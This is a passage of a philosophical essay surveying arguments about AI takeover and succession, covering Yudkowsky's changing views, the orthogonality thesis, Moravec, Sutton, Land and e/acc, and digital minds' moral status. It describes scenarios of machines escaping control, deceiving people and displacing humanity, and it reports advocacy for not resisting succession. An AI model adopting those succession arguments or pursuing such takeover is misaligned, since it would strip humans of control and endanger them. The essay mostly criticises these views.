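Yudkowsky's more practical writing put more weight on survival. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe and take the next step, and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. Yudkowsky added that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure".

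He feared nanotechnology most, because he thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He held that people *must* finish an AI before nanotechnological war could destroy humanity completely, and "ideally" before it had killed a substantial fraction. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. So he put the survival of the species ahead of the number of survivors. But under his definitions, if a superintelligence killed every human being and lived on, the result wouldn't be a complete failure, because intelligent life would still exist.

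When discussing publicity, he also predicted that opponents would accuse Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity "regardless of whether or not we admit to it". He may have meant only that softening the message wouldn't prevent the accusation. A hostile reader could take the remark for a confession, but that reading fits badly with the passage about sharing the Singularity with everyone. Still, he had already written that he didn't know whether people would survive, so he could not honestly have promised that they would.

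In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) described humanity's role as "to become or create our successors", and thought that every technological species had the same role. This wording allows for living people to become the successors but doesn't require it.

In his *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000, Yudkowsky gave what he called the survivalist reason for building a superintelligence. He argued that no species can stay at a human level of intelligence for ever, and that sooner or later somebody will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence. In his view, people could only choose which came first, and they should choose the superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience". This argument relies on his views on morality, since there is little reason to want a superintelligence first if it might be as destructive as the weapon.

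He also imagined a "Shiva-Singularity", in which everyone somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He thought humanity might still share it as a goal, since dying to create something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. This is the closest he came to endorsing extinction. He much preferred the future he hoped for, in which all people would grow without limit, and he compared the Shiva-Singularity only with other ways of dying. But a person with young grandchildren and forty good years left might reasonably prefer to live those years and then die an ordinary death. He also assumed that the successor would be better than we are.

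In the April 2001 revision of the text, he was partway through changing his mind. He had once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical" and that such ethics would look like kindness and love. He now called the first claim "probably true" and the second "unknown". He refused to hope for a happy human future if it went against the ultimate good, but if there was no ultimate good, a happy human future was the meaning he would choose.

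### What the donor would have wanted

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traced the change to a thought he had in 2000, that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His first reply was consistent with everything he had argued so far: if life was meaningless then nothing was right, so it wouldn't be right to respect their wishes either.

But those people would now also have a reason to oppose his project and support one that took their wishes into account. He had thought his argument left nobody on Earth with a justified reason to fight over the intelligence explosion. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer not to die in either case. Taking Atkins's money without providing for that preference seemed dishonest.

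Maria's table has to change if people's wishes count. Suppose that, if there is no objective morality, people would still value staying alive at 50 and a superintelligence would kill them. Building is still worth 10, but not building is now worth 51.5 (1 per cent of 200 plus 99 per cent of 50). The case without an objective morality had cancelled out but now favours not building, so building is better only if Maria puts the chance of an objective morality above about 6 per cent.

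Yudkowsky began to consider what "fallback" morality a programmer might give a machine that found none of its own. He thought he was fixing a minor problem, but he now had to think about what the programmer would write. He had avoided that question for years because he had assumed the machine would work out the answer.

In 2008 he wrote that his mistake had been to treat "should" as a pure force that would compel any mind that worked it out. He had assumed without noticing that whatever compels every mind is what people mean by "right". But a discovery that compelled every mind could still be horrible, and some minds might be unmoved by what is right. He had also decided that morality, consciousness and the existence of the universe were linked mysteries, too hard for human brains and perhaps dependent on unknown physics, and he expected a superintelligence to solve all three. He said that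 he had been trying to manipulate his own confusion as if it were an object.

In this account he dated the argument to 1997 and warned readers not to trust his memory. The surviving posts mostly support him. The interim goal appears in 1996, and the full version of the cancelling step appears by December 1998. He was a little unfair to himself, because his 1996 post had briefly noted that a machine's built-in goals might resist whatever it discovered.

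The account belongs to a series of twelve autobiographical posts, which Yudkowsky presents in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief". His whole plan in 1996 had been to reach powerful AI faster. In a comment on one of the posts, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader worried that anyone who insisted on solving safety first would lose the race to build it. A reply addressed to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, said there is no point in getting there faster "unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome".

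### From discovered values to inherited ones

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky's first long attempt at the new problem, proposed that a machine should treat its goals as an imperfect approximation to what its programmers were trying to give it. If they told it to make people happy and then objected when it started to drug the water supply, it should count the objection as evidence that it had misunderstood its goal, not as an obstacle to remove. Yudkowsky still hoped that such a machine would equal or exceed human philosophers, so it would search for better values, but it would now start from human intentions. Ben Goertzel, who later attacked the institute's "Scary Idea", praised the work as the "most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years.

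By 2004 human wishes had become the standard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and then act where these improved wishes agree. One purpose was to give people less reason to fight over whose values the first machine would have, the same worry that had started his change of mind. The proposal may rely too much on agreement. A monk and a gambler might want different lives even after learning everything, and a machine that acted only where they agreed might do very little for either. Yudkowsky didn't treat the text as final. He jokingly predicted that it would stay current until late June, then added that a new insight had come in two days.

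On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in or before 2002 "completely obsolete". On the same page he repeats the argument from Gandhi's pill, and concludes that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep the goals they started with. In 1998 he had expected the opposite, because he imagined that a machine would ask whether a goal was justified. He later asked what the machine would use to decide. A machine that wants only paperclips would judge a change to wanting justice by its effect on paperclips, and would see that the change leads to fewer of them.

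The later argument seems better, but it depends on the word "precisely". A mind that has conflicting goals, or that can't foresee the effects of rewriting itself, might well change its values by accident, as people do. That wouldn't support the 1998 argument, though, because there is no particular reason to expect accidental changes to lead to good values.

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values would contain "almost nothing of worth", and that getting most of those values right would not be enough. His first example was boredom, which his Fun Theory had treated as a difficulty for people who live a very long time. A powerful mind given every human value except the desire for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it indefinitely. If the missing value were instead the requirement that somebody be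 conscious, the future might be full of impressive activity that nobody experiences.

By the essay's standard, future minds need not have human bodies, and a posthuman could be better than any of us, but intelligence alone would not make such a mind worth having. The examples are most persuasive if one system controls everything and pursues its goals without limit. If many different minds shared the future, one that had lost the desire for novelty might merely be dull. Yudkowsky thought a single dominant system quite likely, and in his 2025 book with Soares he still assumes that the first superintelligence to escape control would determine the outcome for everyone.

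### The orthogonality thesis and the moral realist's reply

Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis in 2012. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine might be better than every human at physics, politics and persuasion and use these skills to calculate more digits of pi. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. Because the thesis is only about which minds are possible, further arguments are needed to show that a typical superintelligence would have a strange goal or that disaster is likely.

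A moral realist believes that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Many realists can accept the orthogonality thesis, since a fact can be real without motivating everyone who knows it. For example, a smoker may know that cigarettes are harmful and still smoke. A realist can reach the conclusion Yudkowsky held in 1998 only by also accepting moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right gives a person some motive to do it.

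Somebody can think that there are moral truths and still see no guarantee that a machine would follow them. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, thinks there are moral truths. In an exchange about unfriendly AI, Yudkowsky included "moral internalism is false" in his own statement of the orthogonality thesis and asked Caplan which parts he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are "not 'automatically nice'" but found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure about.

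An internalist can reply that a machine which states the moral truth but isn't motivated by it hasn't really understood it. A person who says "torture is wrong" with complete indifference does seem to be missing something. But a machine that lacked true moral understanding might still predict what people will call wrong, deceive them about its plans and take their resources. To conclude that people would be safe, the internalist would have to show that a machine couldn't become very powerful without this kind of understanding.

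A more ambitious realist objects to Bostrom's definition of intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may plan perfectly, but his preference seems irrational. If some goals are irrational in themselves, perhaps a fully rational mind would give them up. The example is a good reason to think that rationality includes more than planning. But the man could still build bridges or win elections, and abilities of that kind are what worry people about superintelligence. Whether training a machine to have these abilities would also teach it to respond to reasons, as Parfit understood them, is a separate question.

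The realist has some evidence from history. Educated societies have abolished slavery and extended legal rights to people whom earlier societies ignored, and reasoning seems to have helped. But the people who did the reasoning could already feel sympathy, shame and a wish to justify themselves to others. An argument that slaves suffer as their owners do can move people who care about suffering, but others could accept it without being moved.

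Even if the realist is right that moral truths exist, that a superintelligence would find them and that it would have to act on them, people might not be safe. Those truths might forbid killing us, or they might require the machine to use our atoms for something better. Yudkowsky accepted the second possibility in 1998, when he still believed all three claims.

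## Machines as humanity's heirs

Several well-known AI researchers have argued that intelligent machines will be our children, and that we should leave them the world as parents leave their children a house, without asking for proof that they will be better people. This argument might persuade even someone who doubts that intelligence alone would make a superintelligence good. Some of these researchers have also argued that machines will take over regardless of what anyone wants, so people may as well welcome it.

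The first is an argument from descent and the second an argument from inevitability. The same author often uses both within a page, but they are independent. Machines could be humanity's rightful heirs and never replace it, or they could be certain to replace it without being its descendants.

### Moravec's retirement plan

Hans Moravec popularized the comparison of machines to children in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that people would live off the machines' labour for a time and then, as their "aged parents", "silently fade away".

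Moravec's reasoning starts from culture. In extracts from the book collected in *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he writes that people store more and more of their knowledge outside their genes, in libraries and computers, but that living humans still have to maintain it. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, he argues, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without us, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He describes a world in which cultural change has swept the human race away, but denies that this is oblivion.

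In the 1990s he gave more thought to the aged parents. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected robots to reason like people by about 2040 and to take over most work, which would leave most people without wages. He developed a plan for this in his essays and in *Robot* (1999):

- Governments tax the robot companies and pay the money out as a pension, lowering the retirement age gradually until it reaches birth.
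- Only humans vote. The machines stay in "disenfranchised bondage", which Moravec thought acceptable because engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving.
- Every company's software contains the law, including human rights, and law-abiding companies act together against any that break it.
- People may improve their bodies within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further gives up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, and gets a payment to settle in space.

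The plan has two serious flaws, and Moravec described both. One appears in *The Age of Robots* (1993), a longer version of the essay, where he expected companies to use their close understanding of customers to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". He mentioned this as a fact about marketing, but those customers are also the voters who are supposed to keep the companies under control.

Control could also fail in space, where a bankrupt company might leave a research station among the asteroids with nobody in charge. The station would redesign itself, its built-in laws would matter less as it changed, and it would compete with other such machines for materials and energy. Moravec thought these machines would probably eat any neighbour that fell behind, and that this might be the usual fate of humans who waited too long before leaving Earth. In 1995 he told the journalist Charles Platt,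 in the *Wired* interview "Superhumanism", "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". Platt said the whole system sounded unstable, and Moravec agreed.

Moravec therefore forecast a comfortable retirement for humanity, followed by extinction. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that the machines could "displace us from existence" rather quickly, though people could probably arrange a pleasant old age before fading away. He was "not as alarmed as many" because he considered the machines "ourselves in more potent form". When Platt spoke of our demise, Moravec answered that he didn't consider it one, since a new generation of children doesn't make the previous generation extinct. He added that the machines might one day recreate us in simulation, but this would comfort only people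 who already share his view that a person is a pattern.

### Minsky's children

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, borrowed Moravec's phrase but meant something different by it. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he noted that surgeons already replace worn-out hearts and predicted that they would eventually find ways to replace every part of the brain as well. In doing so, he wrote, "we'll be making ourselves into machines". He therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, because that question divides the world into "us" and "them".

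People who replace their brains piece by piece would become their own heirs, if they survive the process at all. But Minsky also wanted to design new minds that think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute would seem to them like a year. He asked what these "mind-children" should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide. They would be new beings rather than transformed people, and anyone who had kept a biological brain would have good reason to think in terms of "us" and "them". Minsky did not propose supporting such people or reserving a place for them, and remarked only that most people would fear change.

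While preparing the article, he also held informal polls, in which at least three quarters of his audiences seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. This worried him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous because they had little to lose. He would presumably have had the same worry about Moravec's ideal parent, who bows out once there is nothing left to contribute.

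Minsky answered the question in his title, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", with "Yes, but they will be our children." He added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the struggle of evolution, and that our job is to see that their work doesn't go to waste. This may be a reason to want minds of some kind to continue, but it gives no special importance to the minds that exist now.

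### When an heir loses the inheritance

Parents usually accept that their children will replace them, because they love their children and because the children will probably care about many of the same things. The parents were also going to die anyway, and the children aren't the cause.

The analogy between machines and children can hold even when parent and child disagree about a lot, but it fails when they have nothing in common except that one produced the other. Two pacifists whose son joins the army may be appalled and still be glad that he will outlive them, because he loves his friends, laughs at their jokes and would be sorry to see a child hurt. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would share none of this with the people who made it. People also make plastic waste, and nobody is comforted that it will outlast them.

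The publisher's description of Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1999) quotes him as expecting machines that learn our skills and "share our goals and values". He also argued that machines in space might stay decent because they would live for a very long time and remember billions of acquaintances, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. But a good reputation is valuable among those who have something to trade. A machine could be scrupulously honest with its peers and still treat people the way people treat ants, because people would have nothing to offer it and its peers would think no less of it.

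The analogy between machines and heirs fails if the machines kill humanity, even if they share human values. In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a teenager in New York state, poisoned his grandfather, who had named him in his will. Elmer was a real descendant with a valid claim on paper, but in 1889 the state's highest court refused to let him inherit, without considering whether the poison had been painless.

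The comparison of machines to children also leaves out people's human children. If machines displaced humanity in 2060, they would displace the children of people alive now, and those children would be in the middle of their lives. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically.

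### Hanson on descendants and drifting values

Robin Hanson, an economist who would rather rely on property law than on shared values, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape the behaviour of their descendants, and he thinks people now pass most of these on through culture rather than DNA. In his view, people are giving AIs tendencies towards friendship, laughter, markets and law, which the AIs will pass on to the AIs they build. Since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange ones, he concludes that anyone who fights AIs for being strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

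This definition of a descendant is too generous. The Romans took over Greek art, philosophy and gods, so in Hanson's sense they were partly descendants of the Greeks. In 146 BC a Roman army destroyed Corinth, killed most of the men and sold the women and children into slavery. The Corinthians who fought back weren't making a mistake. Natural selection also favours a man who fathers a hundred children by deceit, so what it favours doesn't matter much.

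Hanson compares AI to the settlement of space. He thinks it is a mistake to argue that nobody should leave Earth because the settlers would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might kill them. The settlers don't exist yet, he says, and will be our descendants as much as anyone on Earth will be. But he allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Applied to AI, the exception covers almost everyone with children, because biological children are much less suited to a world of thinking machines than the machines are.

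He has a better argument about values, which the Quillette article only implies but which he made more directly on his blog. Given enough time, our human descendants would drift away from our values, so the worry that AIs will come to want things we would find alien applies to people too. A devout farmer of 1600 would be horrified to learn how many of us never pray. If such horror were a good enough reason to prevent later generations, the farmer would have been entitled to prevent us. Anyone who objects to machine heirs only because they would be different has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to our distant descendants.

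The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to this argument in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Nazis were human, he said, and people would be right to worry about handing power to a generation of them. Being related to a successor doesn't settle whether to trust it. The possibility that our human descendants will turn out badly is a worry in addition to the one about machines. The speed of the succession also matters. Each human generation raises the next and argues with it for decades, and is not usually killed by it.

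The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the problem in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He conceded a good deal to Hanson. If tiny differences in values lead to wildly different ideals after enough thought, that should be true between two humans as well as between a human and a machine, so people who fear machines for this reason should also fear other people. But he also pointed out that a machine that kills everyone and takes what they own does more than hold unusual values. People have long lived beside others who want different things by relying on tolerance, property and a rule against killing, and the machine would have broken those rules. Pointing to value drift may therefore answer the objection that machines would have strange values, but it doesn't address the objection that they would kill people.

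### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton has defended succession more openly than any other leading AI researcher. He is a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward. According to *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, he said in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The first phrase matches Moravec's synopsis word for word, so Sutton was probably quoting it.

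He set out his reasoning to Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument and its conclusion, and disagreed only about how to feel about succession.

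Sutton's first premise, that nobody is in charge, is true at the moment, but a divided world can still hold a technology back. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly reported a cloned human, although there is no world government to forbid it. AI is a harder case, because cloning offers a country little wealth or military power. Sutton is also campaigning to keep his premise true. At a conference in Edmonton, he spoke against central control and for "decentralized cooperation", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

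The second step is plausible, though people may build a superintelligence before they understand one. Succession could still happen, but it would lack part of what Sutton admires about it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, from dust through stars and planets to life and then to designed things. He told Patel that living things copy themselves without knowing how they work, but people will understand the intelligence they design and so be able to change it. Patel described the likely heirs as "entities we don't fully understand". If that is right, researchers are still making minds without knowing how they work.

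The third step follows fairly easily from the first two, since a company that has built a human-level machine has strong commercial reasons to build a better one. The fourth is the weakest. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans don't dominate the rest. Power also depends on numbers, alliances, legal ownership and wanting power. In Moravec's plan, superintelligent companies serve human voters for decades because engineers built them to like it. Sutton could reply that some machine somewhere will want power, and that "over time" is long enough for it to succeed. Moravec's bankrupt research station supports that reply. But the conclusion then depends on a failure of control, which people can make more or less likely.

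Even if all four steps of Sutton's argument hold, they lead to either AI or augmented humans being in charge. If people who have improved their own brains take charge, power will have passed to posthumans without anyone having to die. The argument gives no reason to expect AI to take charge instead, so it doesn't show that the end of the human species is inevitable.

### From "it will happen" to "it is good"

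In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) described AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concluded that people should embrace it with courage and pride. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something inevitable can still be harmful. The sun will inevitably boil away the oceans, which is no reason for pride, and people who know a river will flood protect themselves by building on higher ground.

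Sutton was more careful with Patel and accepted that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel compared the Industrial Revolution with the Bolshevik one and said that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s should have asked what kind before supporting it. Sutton answered that people should not feel entitled to a good future because they were here first, and should attend to their own lives and families instead of trying to control the universe. But superintelligent machines could affect those lives and families, so even a father whose only ambition is to see his daughter grow up has an interest in what the machines do.

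It is also odd to urge people not to resist something inevitable, since their resistance couldn't stop it. The best argument for the advice is that hopeless resistance can still cause harm, and Sutton did say that people who try to impose their idea of the future will end up in conflict with one another.

Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his four steps. People can't decline what is bound to happen, although they might be allowed to live apart from it, like Moravec's pensioners on Earth. Somebody would then have to protect them from much more powerful neighbours, but according to Sutton's first step, nobody is in a position to do so.

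Moravec also gave conflicting answers about whether people had a choice. He compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and when Platt asked about the rights of those who objected, he said that they would get used to it. Then he said that he was only giving people a choice, because the market would offer them better and better robots and they could refuse to buy. But a family buying a robot to clean the house would not be asked whether they want machines to evolve unsupervised in the asteroid belt.

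Nick Bostrom had described a world in which competition produces humanity's heirs and nobody benefits. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he imagined uploaded minds that hand over one mental task after another to specialised software because it does the work more cheaply. Those that keep a taste for music and conversation lose business to those that don't. Eventually the economy is enormous, and there may be nobody in it who feels anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called such a society "a Disneyland without children". The scenario, which he did not offer as a prediction, shows that an unplanned contest can select heirs that are good at surviving and worthless in every other way. He thought only global coordination could reliably prevent this. Sutton's first step rules out such coordination, and his speeches oppose it.

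Sutton makes another argument from the analogy with children. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that he asked in a *Wall Street Journal* interview whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified by the idea, but children gain strength slowly, over some twenty years in which adults can correct them, and end up no stronger than other adults. Society also uses police and prisons to stop adults who kill people, which is somewhat like having the button.

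### Land and the effective accelerationists

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, did not appeal to family feeling. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. A year later, in "Meltdown", he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." These lines are forecasts, and his obvious enjoyment in writing them doesn't show whether he favored the outcome.

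Land gave his reasons for welcoming the outcome much later, in "Will-to-Think" (2014), a blog post that revises Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi and the pill. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land argued that refusing means trusting something higher than intelligence to judge what is right, and he thought nobody could do this consistently. But Gandhi doesn't need a higher guide to refuse. A mother could use her intelligence to see that a pill might make her stop loving her daughter, and turn it down for that reason.

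Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on social media in 2022 and wants to speed up AI. Its founding texts include "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord. They argued that physics favours civilisations that capture more and more energy, called this the "will of the universe", and proposed to follow it. They also wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. This is the argument from inevitability again, with thermodynamics in place of politics, and it has the same gap. If the universe does tend that way, no one needs to help it, and a physical tendency, such as hot tea going cold, doesn't create a duty to further it.

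The investor Marc Andreessen listed both authors and Land among the patron saints of his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). But he wrote there that the combination of technology and markets is "not anti-human" and works for us. So a person can share the movement's heroes and its enthusiasm for speed and still expect humans to remain the beneficiaries.

### Where each of them stands

Each stance in this table is towards succession, and the last column gives what the author expected for biological humans.

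| Author | Stance | Passage that supports it | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Works for it | "It behooves us to give them every advantage" (Moravec) | A pension, then extinction with successors |
| Minsky | Prefers it | "delivered from the limitations of biology" (Minsky) | Many turn themselves into machines; he doesn't discuss the rest |
| Hanson | Accepts it | AIs "will pass on your genes, and are your descendants" (Quillette) | He sees no reason to expect AIs to kill everyone soon |
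| Sutton | Prefers it | "we should be proud that we are giving rise to this great transition" (Patel) | Open; change should be voluntary |
| Land | Prefers it | The argument about Gandhi's pill in "Will-to-Think" | None survive |
| Jezos and bayeslord | Work for it | The proposal to follow the "will of the universe" | No special place |

Of the six, only Moravec both forecast the end of biological humanity in some detail and spent his career building the machines he expected to cause it. His aim was "expanded possibilities" rather than humanity's end, and he told Platt that pushing towards them was the most productive use of his time. He also thought the people who disappeared would lose very little.

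Sutton's position is harder to classify. In a 2015 talk quoted in the Jacobin cover story, he supposed that everything fails and AI kills us all, then asked whether it would be so bad if intelligent life went on in some form other than ours. That question is about accepting extinction, whereas his pride in the transition is a preference for succession. Ten years later, he told Patel that nobody should impose the change on people. An account of his views needs both remarks, because the 2015 question alone makes him sound indifferent to whether people die, and the later remark alone leaves that question out.

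## How much posthuman minds should count

Even if machines are our heirs, there is still the question of how much their interests should count against ours while both are alive. Writers who give those interests great weight rely on three different claims and often fail to distinguish them. To see how the claims differ, suppose a hospital's failing generator can support only one of two patients: Rosa, who is forty and on a ventilator, or a conscious mind that runs on a computer in the basement.

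- Equal status: the machine has experiences like Rosa's and can expect forty more years, as she can. Its interests count as much as hers, so the doctor might toss a coin.
- Greater stakes: the machine can expect four thousand good years. Each of them counts no more than one of Rosa's, but the machine has a hundred times as many to lose.
- Higher status: the machine can expect forty years, but it is a higher kind of being, so each of its years and each of its pains counts for more than one of hers.

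Someone who accepts that the machine is Rosa's equal can still think the doctor should toss a coin in all three cases, because equals deserve equal chances however long they expect to live. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky defended equal status, while Bostrom and Carl Shulman explored the possibility that a machine could have more at stake than a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that some minds could have higher status than ours. Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains, described a political movement that would worship higher minds.

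### The material of a mind

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, wrote that "carbon-chauvinism is objectionable on the same grounds as racism". He developed the idea with Yudkowsky in Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), *The ethics of artificial intelligence*. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they work in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that runs their minds. A companion principle covers origins, so a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby, and an engineered mind would have the same status as an identical one that grew naturally.

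The principle is hard to reject, but it doesn't imply that a computer can be conscious, and it applies only when the two minds match. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that, by wide agreement, the AI systems of their time had no moral status. They thought people would need a strong reason to hurt a machine that could feel pain but had no language, just as they would to hurt a mouse. People can also have different duties to minds of equal status, as parents owe more to their own child than to an identical child who isn't theirs.

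They then considered an uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain. One second for us would be about 17 minutes for the upload, and if it were in pain and a technician took an hour to arrive, it would experience about six weeks of suffering. They suggested, without arguing for it, that what counts is how long an experience lasts for the one having it. If so, a fast mind could have a much stronger claim than Rosa to the next hour of a doctor's time, even though both have the same status.

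### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argued that engineers might one day build such creatures, which would be superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They called them "super-beneficiaries" because they thought "monster" might be offensive.

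Shulman and Bostrom listed nine ways a digital mind might become a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. Some are fairly ordinary. Software is quick to copy, and a digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Other routes are more speculative. They suggested that evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could build minds without this imbalance, whose greatest pleasures are as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

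If well-being consists of getting what one wants, the engineers could also make minds that want very little. One of the paper's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, so it would already be perfectly satisfied. I doubt many people would give up a meal to create another such mind, which seems a better reason to doubt that theory of well-being than to create these minds.

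*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the earlier paper for conflating two ways digital minds could outweigh a person. A single digital mind might gain more from a resource than any human could, or a huge number of ordinary digital minds might gain more in total. Only the single mind fits the definition of a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters to someone who would refuse to take Rosa's ventilator for any number of small benefits to others, but might give it to one patient with far more to lose.

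People who reject utilitarianism also face this problem. Suppose a government pays every citizen the same basic income, and digital citizens can copy themselves in minutes. As the copies multiply, the money is divided among more citizens, and each payment falls towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a person needs for food. The copies would also soon outvote humans. To prevent this, the government would have to favour humans or limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom argued that limits could be fair, because we would want similar limits on ourselves if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor.

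### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom then compared three ways to divide the world's resources. The last column of this table adds the invented assumption that digital minds make the economy a million times larger than it is today.

| Policy | Super-beneficiaries get | Humans get | Total human wealth, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 100% | 1,000,000 times |
| B | 100% | Nothing | None |
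| C | 99.99% | 0.01% | 100 times |

A total utilitarian would consider policy C about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom thought C might also be at least 90 per cent as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because the economy would be so much larger. They therefore recommended making C more likely and both A and B less likely, to hedge against being wrong about ethics and to avoid conflict.

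The bargain depends on enormous growth, because the economy would have to be 10,000 times its present size before a ten-thousandth of it matched what people have now. If it grew only a thousandfold, policy C would leave humanity with a tenth of its present wealth. The figure of 90 per cent also assumes that people soon have nearly everything they want. If every tenfold increase in wealth benefited people equally, a millionfold economy would give them six such increases under A but only two under C, or a third of the gain. Even so, two tenfold increases would be a very good outcome for people who might otherwise get policy B.

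The paper acknowledges that this bargain would be hard to keep. Once super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would want to give them the last ten-thousandth of resources as well, and let humanity perish unless it was still useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggested creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the human share. They compared this to protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Privileges can outlast their holders' power, as the British royals' have, but the Bolsheviks killed the Russian royal family after the tsar lost his.

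Some readers will object to building minds that agree in advance. Shulman and Bostrom took this objection seriously, because many people would object to engineering a child's genes to make it obedient. They replied that programmers have to give a machine some preferences, and could perhaps do so without leaving it in conflict with itself. This reply is more convincing for the minds in policy C, which would keep almost everything, than for Moravec's robots, which he expected to enjoy their bondage.

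### Higher status, and the word "speciesist"

Most people think it is better to save a human than a bird. Bostrom and Yudkowsky noted that this could be because the human has a higher status, or because the two have equal status and the human has more to lose. Anyone who prefers the second explanation has no reason to think that a superintelligence would have a higher status than we do, although it might have more to lose.

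In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan argued that a being's moral status depends on its psychological capacities. If those capacities can exceed ours, perhaps moral status can too. Shulman and Bostrom called a being with higher moral status than humans a super-patient. They described the possibility of such beings as controversial, because others hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed.

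Hugo de Garis predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) that machines with brain-like computers would raise the main political question of the twenty-first century. He called a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he divided humanity into Cosmists, who would want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would want to stop them. The Cosmists would see building artilects as a religion and the destiny of the species, and failing to build them as a "cosmic tragedy". The Terrans would answer that artilects might come to see people as pests, and that nobody could rule this out.

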